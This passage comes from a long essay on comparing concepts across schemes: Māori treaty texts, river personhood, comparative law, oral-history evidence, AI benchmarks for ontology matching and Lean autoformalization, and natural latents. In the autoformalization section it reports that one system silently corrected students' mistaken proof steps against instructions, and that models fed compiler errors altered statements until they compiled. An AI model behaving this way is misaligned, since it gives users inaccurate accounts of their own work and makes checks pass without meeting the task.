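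The Cabinet also decided that each provision should name both the Treaty of Waitangi and te Tiriti o Waitangi, the usual name for the Māori text. The Ministry calls such standardization a drafting matter that leaves policy unchanged, but the two texts don't mean the same thing. Parts of the education law had referred to te Tiriti alone, and adding the English text there brings in a cession of sovereignty that, according to the Waitangi Tribunal, the northern signatories never made. The Waitangi Tribunal (2026) found in May that the education changes breached the treaty's principles, partly because the Crown had not properly consulted Māori. In July, the Waitangi Tribunal (2026) made similar findings about the proposals for 18 other statutes.

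The government was free to disagree because the Tribunal's recommendations are not legally binding, as Te Ao Māori News' *Tribunal Crown governance denied Te Raki Maori authority guaranteed by Te Tiriti* (2025) notes. That article covers the second stage of the northern inquiry, in which the Tribunal recommended requiring local councils to enter partnership agreements with Māori. Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects tribunal call to halt Treaty clause review* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon defended the 2026 changes as a way to provide "clarity and certainty", while Labour leader Chris Hipkins promised to scrap them.

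A minister confirmed in August that the main bill would not pass before the election, though Tukaki (2026), in *MAD END-OF-TERM TIRITI DASH*, describes three new bills on Treaty references in September. The November election left the governing coalition short of a majority and needing support from the small Opportunity Party, according to The Irish Times' *Ruling coalition fails to win majority in New Zealand election* (2026). The future of the changes therefore depends partly on who forms the next government.

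### A river as a legal person

In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament tried to express in a statute how the iwi, or tribes, of the Whanganui River think of it. The Whanganui Chronicle quotes Gerrard Albert, a spokesman for Whanganui Iwi, as saying that they had always seen the river as "a single living being from the mountains to the sea". Section 12 of the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* comes close to this, recognizing Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole" that includes the river's physical and metaphysical elements. Section 14 makes Te Awa Tupua a legal person, which Kelly (2020) describes as a first for any river.

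A legal person is anything that can have its own legal rights and duties, as a company can. Two people, one nominated by the iwi and one by the Crown, act in the river's name and must promote its health. The Act transferred the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to the river itself. When officials make certain decisions that affect the river, some laws require them to "recognise and provide for" its status, and others to "have particular regard" to it. The officials must explain in writing how they did so.

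Legal personhood captures the idea that the river is one thing with interests of its own, which someone can defend even when nobody's property has been damaged. It expresses the relationship between the river and its people less well. The Act includes the saying "I am the River and the River is me", and explains it as an inalienable connection and a responsibility. Nobody could infer that from legal personhood, since companies are also legal persons and their directors don't usually consider themselves identical to the company. Personhood also has consequences that have little to do with the river being a living ancestor. For example, the river can register as a charity, and for tax purposes the river and its two representatives count as the same person.

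The Act also differs from the agreement behind it. The New Zealand Government's *Whanganui River Deed of Settlement* (2014) describes the river's values as "natural law" that binds the people and the river to each other, whereas the Act calls them "intrinsic values". The change matters because officials weigh values but must obey laws. But it may matter less than it seems, because under the Act courts must also choose the interpretation that best furthers the deed.

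The clearest gap concerns water. Under section 16, the Act does not affect rights in water or fish, or existing private property in the river, unless it expressly provides otherwise. So Parliament described the river as indivisible but left intact other people's rights over parts of it. Reynecke (2022) argues that personhood allowed the Crown to avoid the Māori claim to power, property and sovereignty, and calls the Act's framework "instrumentally hollow". This is a fair criticism of how the Act treats water, but it is too strong as a description of the whole Act, since the river owns land and officials may treat its status as the deciding factor.

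Much of the Act works through duties under other laws, so changes to those laws can alter what the river's status achieves. The version of the Act in force in July 2026 still relied on the Resource Management Act 1991 for some of the river's powers in planning. Parliament passed the replacement for that law in September, and Tukaki (2026), in *RMA REPLACEMENT PASSES*, reports that the conservation group Forest & Bird warned that the new system could weaken environmental protection. Parliament also had to fit the river into ordinary land law. The *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill* (2026), which also became law in September, returns land to the river's people. One clause deals with parcels whose legal descriptions may include part of the bed that already belongs to the river.

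### Comparing laws by the problems they solve

Lawyers who compare legal systems have long known that similar names can be misleading. In *An Introduction to Comparative Law*, Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz recommended comparing rules that serve the same function. Their method is to start with a practical problem, describe it without the technical terms of any one legal system, and look for whatever each system uses to solve it.

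Careless promises are one such problem. In English law, a simple promise usually binds a person only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. German law has no such requirement, but a promise to make a gift binds only if a notary has recorded it. A lawyer looking for "consideration" in the German code would find nothing, but a functional comparison shows that both systems make it hard to commit oneself to a gift by accident. In such a comparison, the Nakaminato shipwreck certificate would also correspond to the formal statement a captain today may make before a notary after a storm, since both can protect a crew from blame.

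Zweigert and Kötz also presumed that developed legal systems reach similar practical results, and told researchers who found a large difference to check their work. Günter Frankenberg objected in 1985 that comparatists tend to treat the problems and solutions of their own legal systems as universal. Pierre Legrand went further, arguing that law is part of a culture and that comparatists should expect difference. His approach, like Viveiros de Castro's method of translation, risks exaggerating the differences.

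Ralf Michaels gave a more careful defence of the method in 2006. He argued that two institutions are equivalent only with respect to a chosen function and may differ in every other way. This works well for promises, where lawyers in both countries can agree on what the rules are for, but it is harder to apply to the Whanganui River. A well-run environmental agency might do as well as a legal person at keeping a river clean, but it is no substitute if the function is to let a people fulfil their obligations to the river. The parties to the settlement disagreed partly about which of these functions the law was meant to serve, so the method could not have decided between them.

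### Oral histories as evidence of title

Courts also have to decide how to treat a tradition that records land ownership in its own way. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia*, hereditary chiefs of the Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en peoples claimed about 58,000 square kilometres of the province. Their evidence included the Gitxsan *adaawk*, sacred accounts of a group's ancestors and territories, and the Wet'suwet'en *kungax*, songs or dances that connect people to their land. Both peoples perform these at feasts, where other chiefs can witness and confirm them.

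The trial judge, Allan McEachern, heard the oral histories but in 1991 gave them almost no independent weight. He thought they mixed fact with belief, lacked detail about particular places, and were not known well enough outside the communities. In one *adaawk*, a giant grizzly bear comes down a valley and destroys what lies in its path. The chiefs' experts presented evidence of a landslide there about 3,500 years ago, but McEachern was not persuaded that the story recorded it. This match was open to the same doubts as other matches between stories and ancient disasters.

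In 1997 the Supreme Court of Canada held that McEachern had made a legal error. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer pointed out that most oral histories have the features McEachern complained of, so McEachern's approach would have led courts to undervalue them in nearly every case. Peoples without written records from before European settlement could then hardly ever prove their claims. Lamer held that courts must adapt the rules of evidence and place oral histories on an equal footing with historical documents, while judging them case by case. The Court ordered a new trial rather than finding that the chiefs owned the land, and that trial never took place.

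A court can give an oral history equal footing and still not believe it. In *Mitchell v. M.N.R.* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a Mohawk claim to bring goods across the border duty-free. It warned judges not to give such evidence more weight than it can reasonably support. But in 2014 the Court recognized the Tsilhqot'in Nation's title to a large area of British Columbia, after a trial at which elders' oral histories were an important part of the evidence.

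When the Gitxsan perform an *adaawk* at a feast, they recount the group's past and assert its title, and the guests' acceptance helps to confirm that title under Gitxsan law. A Canadian judge who accepts the same *adaawk* as evidence of where people lived has accepted what it reports but not its legal effect. To prove their title under the test in *Delgamuukw*, the chiefs had to show that their people occupied the land exclusively when the Crown asserted sovereignty. In 1999 the Anishinaabe legal scholar John Borrows made a related criticism, that the Supreme Court had taken the Crown's sovereignty for granted without requiring the Crown to show what entitled it to assert it.

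## How AI systems judge equivalence today, and how often they are right

Two hospitals that want to combine their records may have hundreds of thousands of terms to compare, so they need software to make most of the comparisons. Much of the newest software relies on language models. Researchers have measured how well these models judge whether medical terms, sentences and mathematical statements mean the same thing. The models do fairly well when both sides use similar categories. No published test seems to measure whether a model can recognize equivalent claims from different conceptual schemes, so the evidence about cases like the Treaty of Waitangi and the Cascadia stories is indirect.

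### Matching medical terms

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary for health records. It is a formal ontology, which means a published classification that software can read. It gives each concept a label, often with some synonyms, and states which concepts are kinds of which others. Ontology matching means finding which concepts in two formal ontologies correspond. One standard test matches 34,562 concepts from SNOMED CT against 89,180 from a classification of human anatomy. That makes about three billion pairs, far too many to put to a language model one by one.

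Systems therefore narrow the list of candidates before a language model judges them. They turn the text about each concept into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and keep only the candidates whose embeddings are closest to that of the concept being matched. Many entries have little more than a label, so *GenOM* (Song, Chen and Schmidt, 2026) first has a language model write a definition of each concept.

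Most systems look only for equivalent concepts, and a few look only for broader ones. But nobody knows in advance whether a concept has an equivalent, and mistaking a broader concept for an equivalent one can cause problems. If a system treated "alveolar epithelium", the lining of the air sacs in the lungs, as equivalent to "epithelium", a search for lung tissue would also return records about skin.

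*AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for both relations in one process. The system gives a language model five candidates and asks whether any has the same meaning at the same level of specificity. If the model picks one, a second question has it compare that choice with its closest parent and child in the hierarchy, in case one of them fits better. If it picks none, the system asks it for the nearest broader concept, moving up the hierarchy when necessary. The table compares this process with asking a single question about the same five candidates, using GPT-4.1-mini for both.

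| Task | Equivalent found, AgentMap | Equivalent found, single question | Broader concept found, AgentMap | Broader concept found, single question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 95.7% | 93.6% | 35.4% | 13.2% |
| Drugs | 98.1% | 98.1% | 37.8% | 2.6% |
| Diseases | 94.4% | 94.0% | 51.3% | 36.2% |
| Food | 75.3% | 71.3% | 17.4% | 8.9% |

The single question does badly on broader concepts partly because the right answer is often not among the five candidates. Adding the candidates' parents, grandparents and children raised its score on drugs from 2.6% to 18.4%. The scoring is also strict. To create cases without an equivalent, Song and colleagues deleted the true counterpart and treated its parent as the only correct answer. A system that picked the grandparent, which is also a broader concept, would be marked wrong.

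The high scores for equivalents probably include many easy cases. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2026) tested models only on pairs for which LogMap, an older matching program, gave uncertain results. Averaged over nine tasks, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 82% of the correct pairs and rejected 73% of the wrong ones. Using its answers improved the final matching about as much as using those of a simulated expert who was wrong 20% of the time, though no real experts took part. To check whether a model had memorized the published answers, the researchers asked it about concepts using only their identification codes, and it did hardly better than chance.

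The most common error on these hard pairs was accepting two terms as equivalent when they were not. In a comparison of mouse and human anatomy, the older Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 99% of the correct pairs but rejected only 32% of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 95% and rejected 74%. Current models are much stronger than any of these and would probably do better.

AI systems can also wrongly match categories that have the same name. *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, a 2026 study of formal ontologies for defence, compares classifications of the most general categories, such as objects and events. Two versions of a 30-billion-parameter model each answered twelve matching questions, and one got six right and the other seven. Both matched "Event" in one classification with "event" in another, although the two were not counterparts, and extra training on the first classification did not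 help. Twelve questions are too few to measure accuracy, but this test comes closer than the medical ones to comparing conceptual schemes because the classifications differ on what the basic categories are.

### Exact matches, close matches and long chains

Libraries dealt with this problem before language models were applied to it. The Simple Knowledge Organization System, a 2009 web standard for subject headings and similar lists, distinguishes exact matches from close ones. Two concepts are a close match if people could use them interchangeably in some searches, and an exact match if there is high confidence that they are interchangeable across a wide range of uses. The standard also has links for broader, narrower and related concepts.

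Exact matches are transitive, so if A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C. The standard deliberately does not make close matches transitive, because small differences can add up along a chain. *KROMA* (Nguyen, Barcelos and colleagues, 2025) presents a matching system of the same name that requires similarity to be transitive, and its example puts "mammal", "vertebrate", "animal" and "organism" in one group of equivalent concepts. Neighbours in that list are close enough for some purposes, but software that treated the whole group as one concept would count bacteria as mammals.

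In the Web Ontology Language, a "same as" link means that two names refer to one thing, so whatever is true under one name is true under the other. In 2010 Harry Halpin, Patrick Hayes and colleagues described how people also used the link between things that were only very similar, or between a thing and something that represented it. In 2018 Wouter Beek, Joe Raad and colleagues followed the chains formed by more than 500 million of these links. The largest group of names linked as the same thing contained 177,794 names, including names for Albert Einstein and many countries.

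If each match in a chain has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of ten matches has about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes. A matching system that is right 95% of the time may therefore be accurate enough to combine two vocabularies but not to link many in a chain.

### When each sentence follows from the other

Researchers often treat two whole sentences as equivalent if each follows from the other, a test called two-way entailment. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect when a language model was making up an answer. They asked the model the same question several times and grouped the answers by meaning, using a language model to judge whether two answers implied each other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong in the same group if the question is about the capital of France.

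They then used entropy to measure how widely the answers were spread over the groups. If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0 bits, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is 1 bit. High entropy suggests the model doesn't know the answer. Grouping by meaning matters because a model that knows the answer may still word it in ten different ways.

The test can miss a difference in meaning when two people use the same ambiguous sentence, because every sentence follows from itself. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, and the two readings produce different lists. Language models often pick one reading without mentioning the other, so Saparina and Lapata trained a model to state each reading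 and answer it separately.

Claims in different vocabularies are harder to compare. If the vocabularies differ only in their units, like bales and koku of rice, a conversion rate is enough. But judging whether "a cassowary is not a *yakt*" follows from "a cassowary can't fly" requires already knowing what the Kalam word *yakt* covers, which the comparison was supposed to establish. Two-way entailment can only check a translation that has already been proposed. A translation may also pass this check if it preserves the original's truth conditions but loses what the original commits people to do.

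Comparing embeddings doesn't require judging whether one claim follows from another, but local vocabulary can still make the similarity scores misleading. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports a small check on English and Chinese sentences containing slang and app names. Some acceptable translations received low or moderate scores because each language used its own local expression.

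### Whether a formal statement says what the mathematician said

In mathematics, software can check the reasoning but not whether a statement means what its author intended. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its core program verifies every step of a proof. When a language model translates a textbook theorem into Lean, the result may compile, meaning that Lean accepts it as well formed, and still mean something different from the theorem.

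*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a true statement whose Lean version looks almost the same but is false. The original says that a nonempty set of real square matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version also uses the word "inverse", but Lean's mathematical library assigns an inverse to every matrix, using the zero matrix when there is no true inverse. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity.

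One study measured how often translations of 227 statements from university textbooks were faithful. It counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of 59 cases, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. For the two newest systems tested, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.

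| System | Compiled | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, drafting and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

For GPT-5.2 with tools, most of the gap between compiling and passing the faithfulness test reflects real translation errors. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 translations that compiled but failed the test were unfaithful. The main cause of the gap was giving the model Lean's error messages. On average, this raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were statements that failed the test. A model that keeps changing a statement until it compiles can easily change the statement's meaning.

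For the two newest models, the gap is mostly due to the judge's mistakes. Two other models reviewed all 54 rejected translations and classified only 4 as translation errors. One of the reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5, was reviewing some of its own translations, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on a reviewer's judgment. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 graded two translations differently although Lean could prove them equivalent.

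Zhang and colleagues explain why we should expect this. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of faithful statements and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 statements are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them and 70 faithful ones, so most of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 faithful ones, so about 92% of its rejections are mistakes. As translators improve, their scores therefore increasingly reflect the judge's mistakes rather than their own. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the two newest models, so their true error rate is unknown.

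A translator can also be too charitable. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts found that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One reason was that Lean would not compile steps with certain mistakes, so the system corrected them, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong. Davidson's interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right, but these students needed to see their mistakes.

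Sometimes the original wording doesn't settle what a faithful translation would be. The instructions for judges in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) allow the verdict "not decidable" when reasonable readings of the source would give different results. This is better than requiring a yes or no, because a judge who must choose will sometimes report a difference of interpretation as an error.

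The standard can also depend on what the translation is for. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), one model translates the Lean code back into English without seeing the textbook, and another judges whether this translation and the textbook's statement each imply the other. The method accepts a Lean statement stronger than the original, because proving it also proves the original, but rejects a weaker one.

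### Proving each statement from the other

If a theorem already has a trusted Lean version, Lean can help compare a new version with it. The obvious test is to prove each statement from the other, but any two theorems pass it. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". Each can be proved from the other because each can be proved without using the other. Carnap's criterion had a similar fault with logical truths.

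Better theorem provers make this worse, because they can prove more unrelated statements outright. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 104 pairs of statements that were not equivalent. Under two of the four sets of instructions, the model wrote proofs in both directions that compiled, for 43 pairs under one set and 45 under the other.

The usual remedy is to limit the proof. The BEq test allows only certain proof commands and checks that the proof mentions the other statement. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced BEq+, a version that runs fixed strategies instead of a language model. These limits partly determine which statements count as equivalent. For example, BEq's commands cannot prove the equivalence of some statements that differ only in their auxiliary variables, so *ProofBridge* (2025) uses a different set.

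A proof can mention a statement without needing it, however. Li and colleagues therefore specify four kinds of step by which one statement may turn into another:

- rearranging its logical parts, for example changing "A and B" to "B and A"
- replacing an expression with one that the library states to be equal or equivalent, such as x + y with y + x
- adding a variable or filling one in
- weakening the statement, for instance by dropping one of two claims joined by "and"

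A chain of such steps must lead from each statement to the other. Statements that aren't equivalent can't pass by weakening one into the other, because the chain back would have to restore the content that the first chain removed.

On 1,303 pairs of statements, Li and colleagues' search program found 65.6% of the equivalent pairs and accepted no pair that was not equivalent. BEq+ found 61.8%, and 95.8% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. These figures use labels that Li and colleagues revised, often after their software had rejected a pair that people had labelled equivalent. On the original labels, their program still scored higher, at 51.4% against 48.8%. In a further test on a slightly different set of pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the proofs and a separate program checked that they used only permitted steps, apart from a few recorded exceptions. This method found 81.1% of the equivalent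 pairs, again with no false acceptances.

So a positive result is now quite reliable, but a negative one means only that the search failed. *ITPEval* (2026) shows how easily a failed search can look like a difference in meaning. One version of a competition problem concludes that x − y = 14,238 using integers, and the other uses natural numbers, for which Lean's subtraction stops at zero. *ITPEval* classes the second version as weaker. But natural-number subtraction can give 14,238 only when x is larger than y, where it agrees with integer subtraction, so the two conclusions seem to be equivalent.

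*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) compares inferential roles more directly. Its method generates test statements from the English original, predicts which of them a faithful translation should imply or follow from, and checks the predictions in Lean. It caught 89.6% of deliberately altered translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful ones, while a language model acting as judge caught 63.3%. In principle the method has the same weakness as unrestricted proof, because any theorem implies any other. The 30-second limit on each proof search probably hides much of this weakness, so a faster prover might make the method worse at telling theorems apart.

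All these tests compare statements written in the vocabulary of one library. Definitional equivalence is closer to comparing conceptual schemes, since it allows each theory's terms to be defined using the other's. SemantEq does not allow such new definitions. Its main assumption is that the library's equations reflect what mathematicians already treat as the same.

### One law, nine formalizations

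In law there is usually no trusted version to compare with. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) asked nine language models to turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations. Another model matched conditions in different trees that seemed to express the same legal concept. A program then searched for every combination of facts on which two trees produced different verdicts.

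Among the 304 pairs of trees with enough matched conditions to compare, only about half always gave the same verdict. The share of conditions that matched was barely correlated with the number of disagreements (0.09), and even in the quarter of pairs with the highest share, only 42% were logically equivalent. Two formalizations of a law can contain nearly all the same concepts and still give different verdicts, because a single "and" in place of an "or" can reverse the result.

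One disagreement concerned Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI. The models' formalizations split four to four on whether it bans a system, sold to police forces, that sorts people by race based on their faces. They differed over whether the exception for law enforcement applies only to lawfully acquired biometric data. The European Commission and civil-society groups also disagree about the structure of this exception, so the split reflects a real ambiguity. Another disagreement came from a plain mistake in one model's formalization, which required two conditions when either was enough.

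The matching step is the weakest part of the method. Vernie and Grabmair chose the model that gave the most consistent matches when they repeated the task, but they could not measure whether its matches were correct. They know of no benchmark for matching formalized laws, and they note that two experts would probably disagree about the right answers. This difficulty would be greater for a benchmark that compares conceptual schemes.

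Tests that compare legal systems have not so far measured judgements of equivalence directly. *CrossLex* (2026) covers contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law in China, California and Germany. It groups rules by the problem they address, as Zweigert and Kötz recommended, and includes wrong answers that swap one jurisdiction's rule for another's. This tests whether a model can keep legal systems apart, but not whether it can judge how far two rules are equivalent, because the benchmark's designers have already decided which rules belong together.

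A model may also apply the wrong country's law without anyone noticing, because the answer can still be fluent and plausible. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) finds that when a question doesn't say which country it is about, the country a model assumes depends on the language of the question. Existing benchmarks are not well suited to catching this error because most of them, according to *TW-LegalBench* (2026), are based on the common-law systems of English-speaking countries.

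### Local concepts and their nearest Western ones

Tests of cultural concepts mostly look at what models write. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) defines cultural flattening as a narrow representation of a culture, and treats stereotyping as the special case in which it consists of stereotypes. If a system's pictures of Japanese streets always had the same few features, that would be flattening even if none of the features was a cliché.

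The clearest measurement comes from *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), in which people and six models gave clues for pictures. Readers needed some cultural knowledge to understand 43% of the human clues but almost none of the models' clues. The models became more figurative when asked, two of them more so than the people, but their clues still hardly ever relied on cultural knowledge. Avoiding cultural references could be sensible for a model that doesn't know who will read the clue, so the result doesn't prove that the models lack the knowledge.

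In another test, a model was prompted for metaphors from different cultures. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) reports that for some combinations of culture and concept, the model kept repeating nearly the same metaphor. When the prompt named no culture, the results were often closest to those for the United States. If a model is used as a neutral judge between two schemes, a description that seems neutral may therefore already reflect one of them. The audit was preliminary and concerned metaphors rather than judgments of equivalence.

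Research on translation comes a little closer to the question. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) finds that translation systems and general language models both make systematic errors with culturally specific expressions, and that existing measures of translation quality miss these errors. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) collects 18,200 examples with the strategies translators use when no direct translation exists. One example is the Spanish *sobremesa*, the time people spend talking at the table after a meal. Whether a translator should keep the Spanish word or explain it depends on the reader. Translating it as "dessert" would be a flattening mistake.

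*Language Unalignability* (2026) questions how such tests choose their correct answers. Benchmarks usually assume that every concept in one language has a counterpart in the other, and that translating there and back preserves the meaning. The paper argues that some concepts have no counterpart, so a model may lose points because the test is wrong. This view is close to Kuhn's local incommensurability, which also allows that most translation works. If the paper is right, benchmarks for different conceptual schemes should sometimes treat "no equivalent" as the correct answer. They should also record which of reference, truth conditions and inferential role each proposed translation preserves.

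## When two world-models must share a concept

Every test discussed so far starts with two descriptions to compare. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when an agent can be sure that a concept in its world-model has a match in another agent's, before seeing that other model.

Proponents of the natural abstraction hypothesis accept Quine's point that two models can make the same predictions and still work quite differently inside, but they think that concepts mostly converge in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it might refer to, and researchers have found recognizable human concepts inside neural networks. As Wentworth states the hypothesis, most human concepts summarize whatever information in one part of the world is relevant to parts far away, and many kinds of mind arrive at roughly the same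 summaries.

### Temperature and two chunks of gas

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and Alice's model gives each combination of results the same probability as Bob's does. Each model explains the results with a latent variable, which nobody observes directly, but the two latents may differ. Alice wants to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

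Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas in a closed container that has settled to an even temperature. Temperature then has two properties, at least to a good approximation:

- **Mediation:** for someone who knows the temperature, the state of one chunk gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either chunk alone is enough to work out the temperature.

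A latent with both properties is a natural latent. A complete record of the molecules in the first chunk mediates, because someone who has it can learn nothing more about the second chunk by looking at the first, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second chunk. The answer to "is the gas above 20 degrees?" is redundant but doesn't mediate, because it leaves out much of what the chunks have in common.

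Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if both agents' latents mediate, Alice's is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is also redundant. A latent that both mediates and is redundant is a natural latent.

To see why redundancy is enough, suppose Alice works out the temperature once from each chunk and always gets the same answer. Bob's latent mediates between the chunks, so once its value is fixed, the chunks are independent, and so are Alice's two answers. Two independent answers can always be equal only if neither can vary. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one temperature, so his latent determines hers.

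Alice's latent has to be redundant, meaning a function of X₁ and of X₂ separately, because she doesn't know which latent Bob uses. He could use X₁ itself, which mediates in the same way as the record of the first chunk, so her latent has to be a function of X₁. He could equally use X₂, so it has to be a function of X₂ as well.

If both latents are natural, each determines the other. If only Alice's is natural, Bob's is guaranteed to determine hers, but hers may not determine his. For example, if Bob keeps track of every molecule in the first chunk, he could calculate the temperature Alice uses, but she couldn't recover his record from it.

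### What the two agents must already share

The theorem has three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things.
- They divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- Bob's latent mediates, so his model fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂.

The second assumption is easy to overlook. Temperature is a natural latent over chunks of gas that contain a great many molecules, but not over single molecules, because the speed of one molecule is poor evidence of the temperature. An agent that divided the gas differently might have no use for the concept.

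The first assumption is hard to satisfy when the agents come from different traditions. A seismologist expects a tsunami in Japan to go with drowned trees somewhere across the Pacific, but the port officials at Nakaminato presumably did not. The theorem applies only to the parts of the world about which both agents expect the same things.

The result still approximately holds when mediation and redundancy fail slightly, but even a small disagreement about probabilities can break it. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives the example of a cable that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a chance of about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, because 50 bits of evidence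 would convince either agent of the other's view. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole message, while the second agent's is empty because it has no correlation to explain.

A commenter on the post replied that concepts may be supposed to behave this way, since one short paper with a decisive experiment can change how researchers think about the whole brain. That seems right, and it limits what the theorem can offer during a scientific revolution. The post also describes a way to construct latents that bounds the mismatch, but the bound loosens as the number of observations grows.

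### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate version with a coin. Carol thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

Here X₁ and X₂ are the two batches. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once Carol knows the bias. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch usually has the same median. After seeing the second batch, Carol has on average about 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first median, compared with 1 bit for a toss-up. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. From a thousand flips, Carol can locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so for about 6% of coins it is unclear which side will come up more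 often.

The theorem then says that knowing the bias leaves uncertainty about the median of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two batches' errors separately lowers this limit to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

The median is easy to share, but by a rough calculation it can account for at most one of the nearly four bits of information that the two batches have in common.

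*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll the same die of unknown bias many times. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. So Alice and Bob can share a rough idea of the bias almost perfectly, but there is always a little information about its exact value that neither can learn alone.

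### When nothing is exactly shared

Exact natural latents are very rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) shows this with a single fair coin toss. Suppose Alice and Bob both record the result, but 1% of the time Bob records a fresh toss instead. Their records still share 0.955 bits of information, compared with 1 bit without the noise. But they can no longer both work out any informative fact with certainty from their own records. All four combinations of heads and tails are possible, so if Alice's answer depended on her record, it would sometimes differ from Bob's.

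The theory therefore has to rely on approximate natural latents, and these have a minimum error too. For two measurements that follow bell curves, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates the best trade-off between mediation and redundancy errors. As the measurements become almost identical, one latent cannot get both errors below about a fifth of a bit. This hardly matters if the measurements share dozens of bits of information. But when they share little, a latent that explains everything they share can have a redundancy error larger than the amount of information they share.

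It is also unclear how often a definite concept can do as well as a fuzzy one. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that whenever a partly random approximate natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too. They withdrew the proof in a post accompanying *Natural Latents* because it had a fatal flaw.

Many concepts people care about are much further from being natural. The Cascadia earthquake of 1700 explains both the drowned cedars in Washington and the flooding in Japan, so it comes close to mediating between them. But it is far from redundant, because only the cedars show where it happened and only the Japanese records show the hour. Someone who predicted both kinds of evidence as well as seismologists do would not need their concept of the earthquake. The theorem would guarantee only what each kind of evidence shows by itself.

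### Condensation

A natural latent is a single quantity, whereas a world-model contains many concepts, some broad and some narrow. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) covers a system of concepts. *Condensation*, a 2025 introduction to the theory, describes an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The score for a set of questions is the amount of text the clerk fetches, so a lower score is better.

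Suppose the questions are about today's weather in three villages. The season is equally likely to be dry or wet. In the dry season each village is sunny or windy, and in the wet season each has rain or fog. Within a season, the two outcomes are equally likely, and each village's weather is independent of the others'. A full report for one village takes 2 bits, one for the season and one for the detail. Reports for two villages take 3 bits and reports for all three take 4, because the villages share a season and it needs to be reported only once.

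| Notebooks | Bits fetched for one village | For two | For three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full report for each village | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One for the season, and one for each village's detail | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A condensation is perfect if it has the lowest possible score for every set of questions, as the third arrangement does. In the general theory, the notebooks are latent variables, and the score counts only what each variable adds to those with wider tags.

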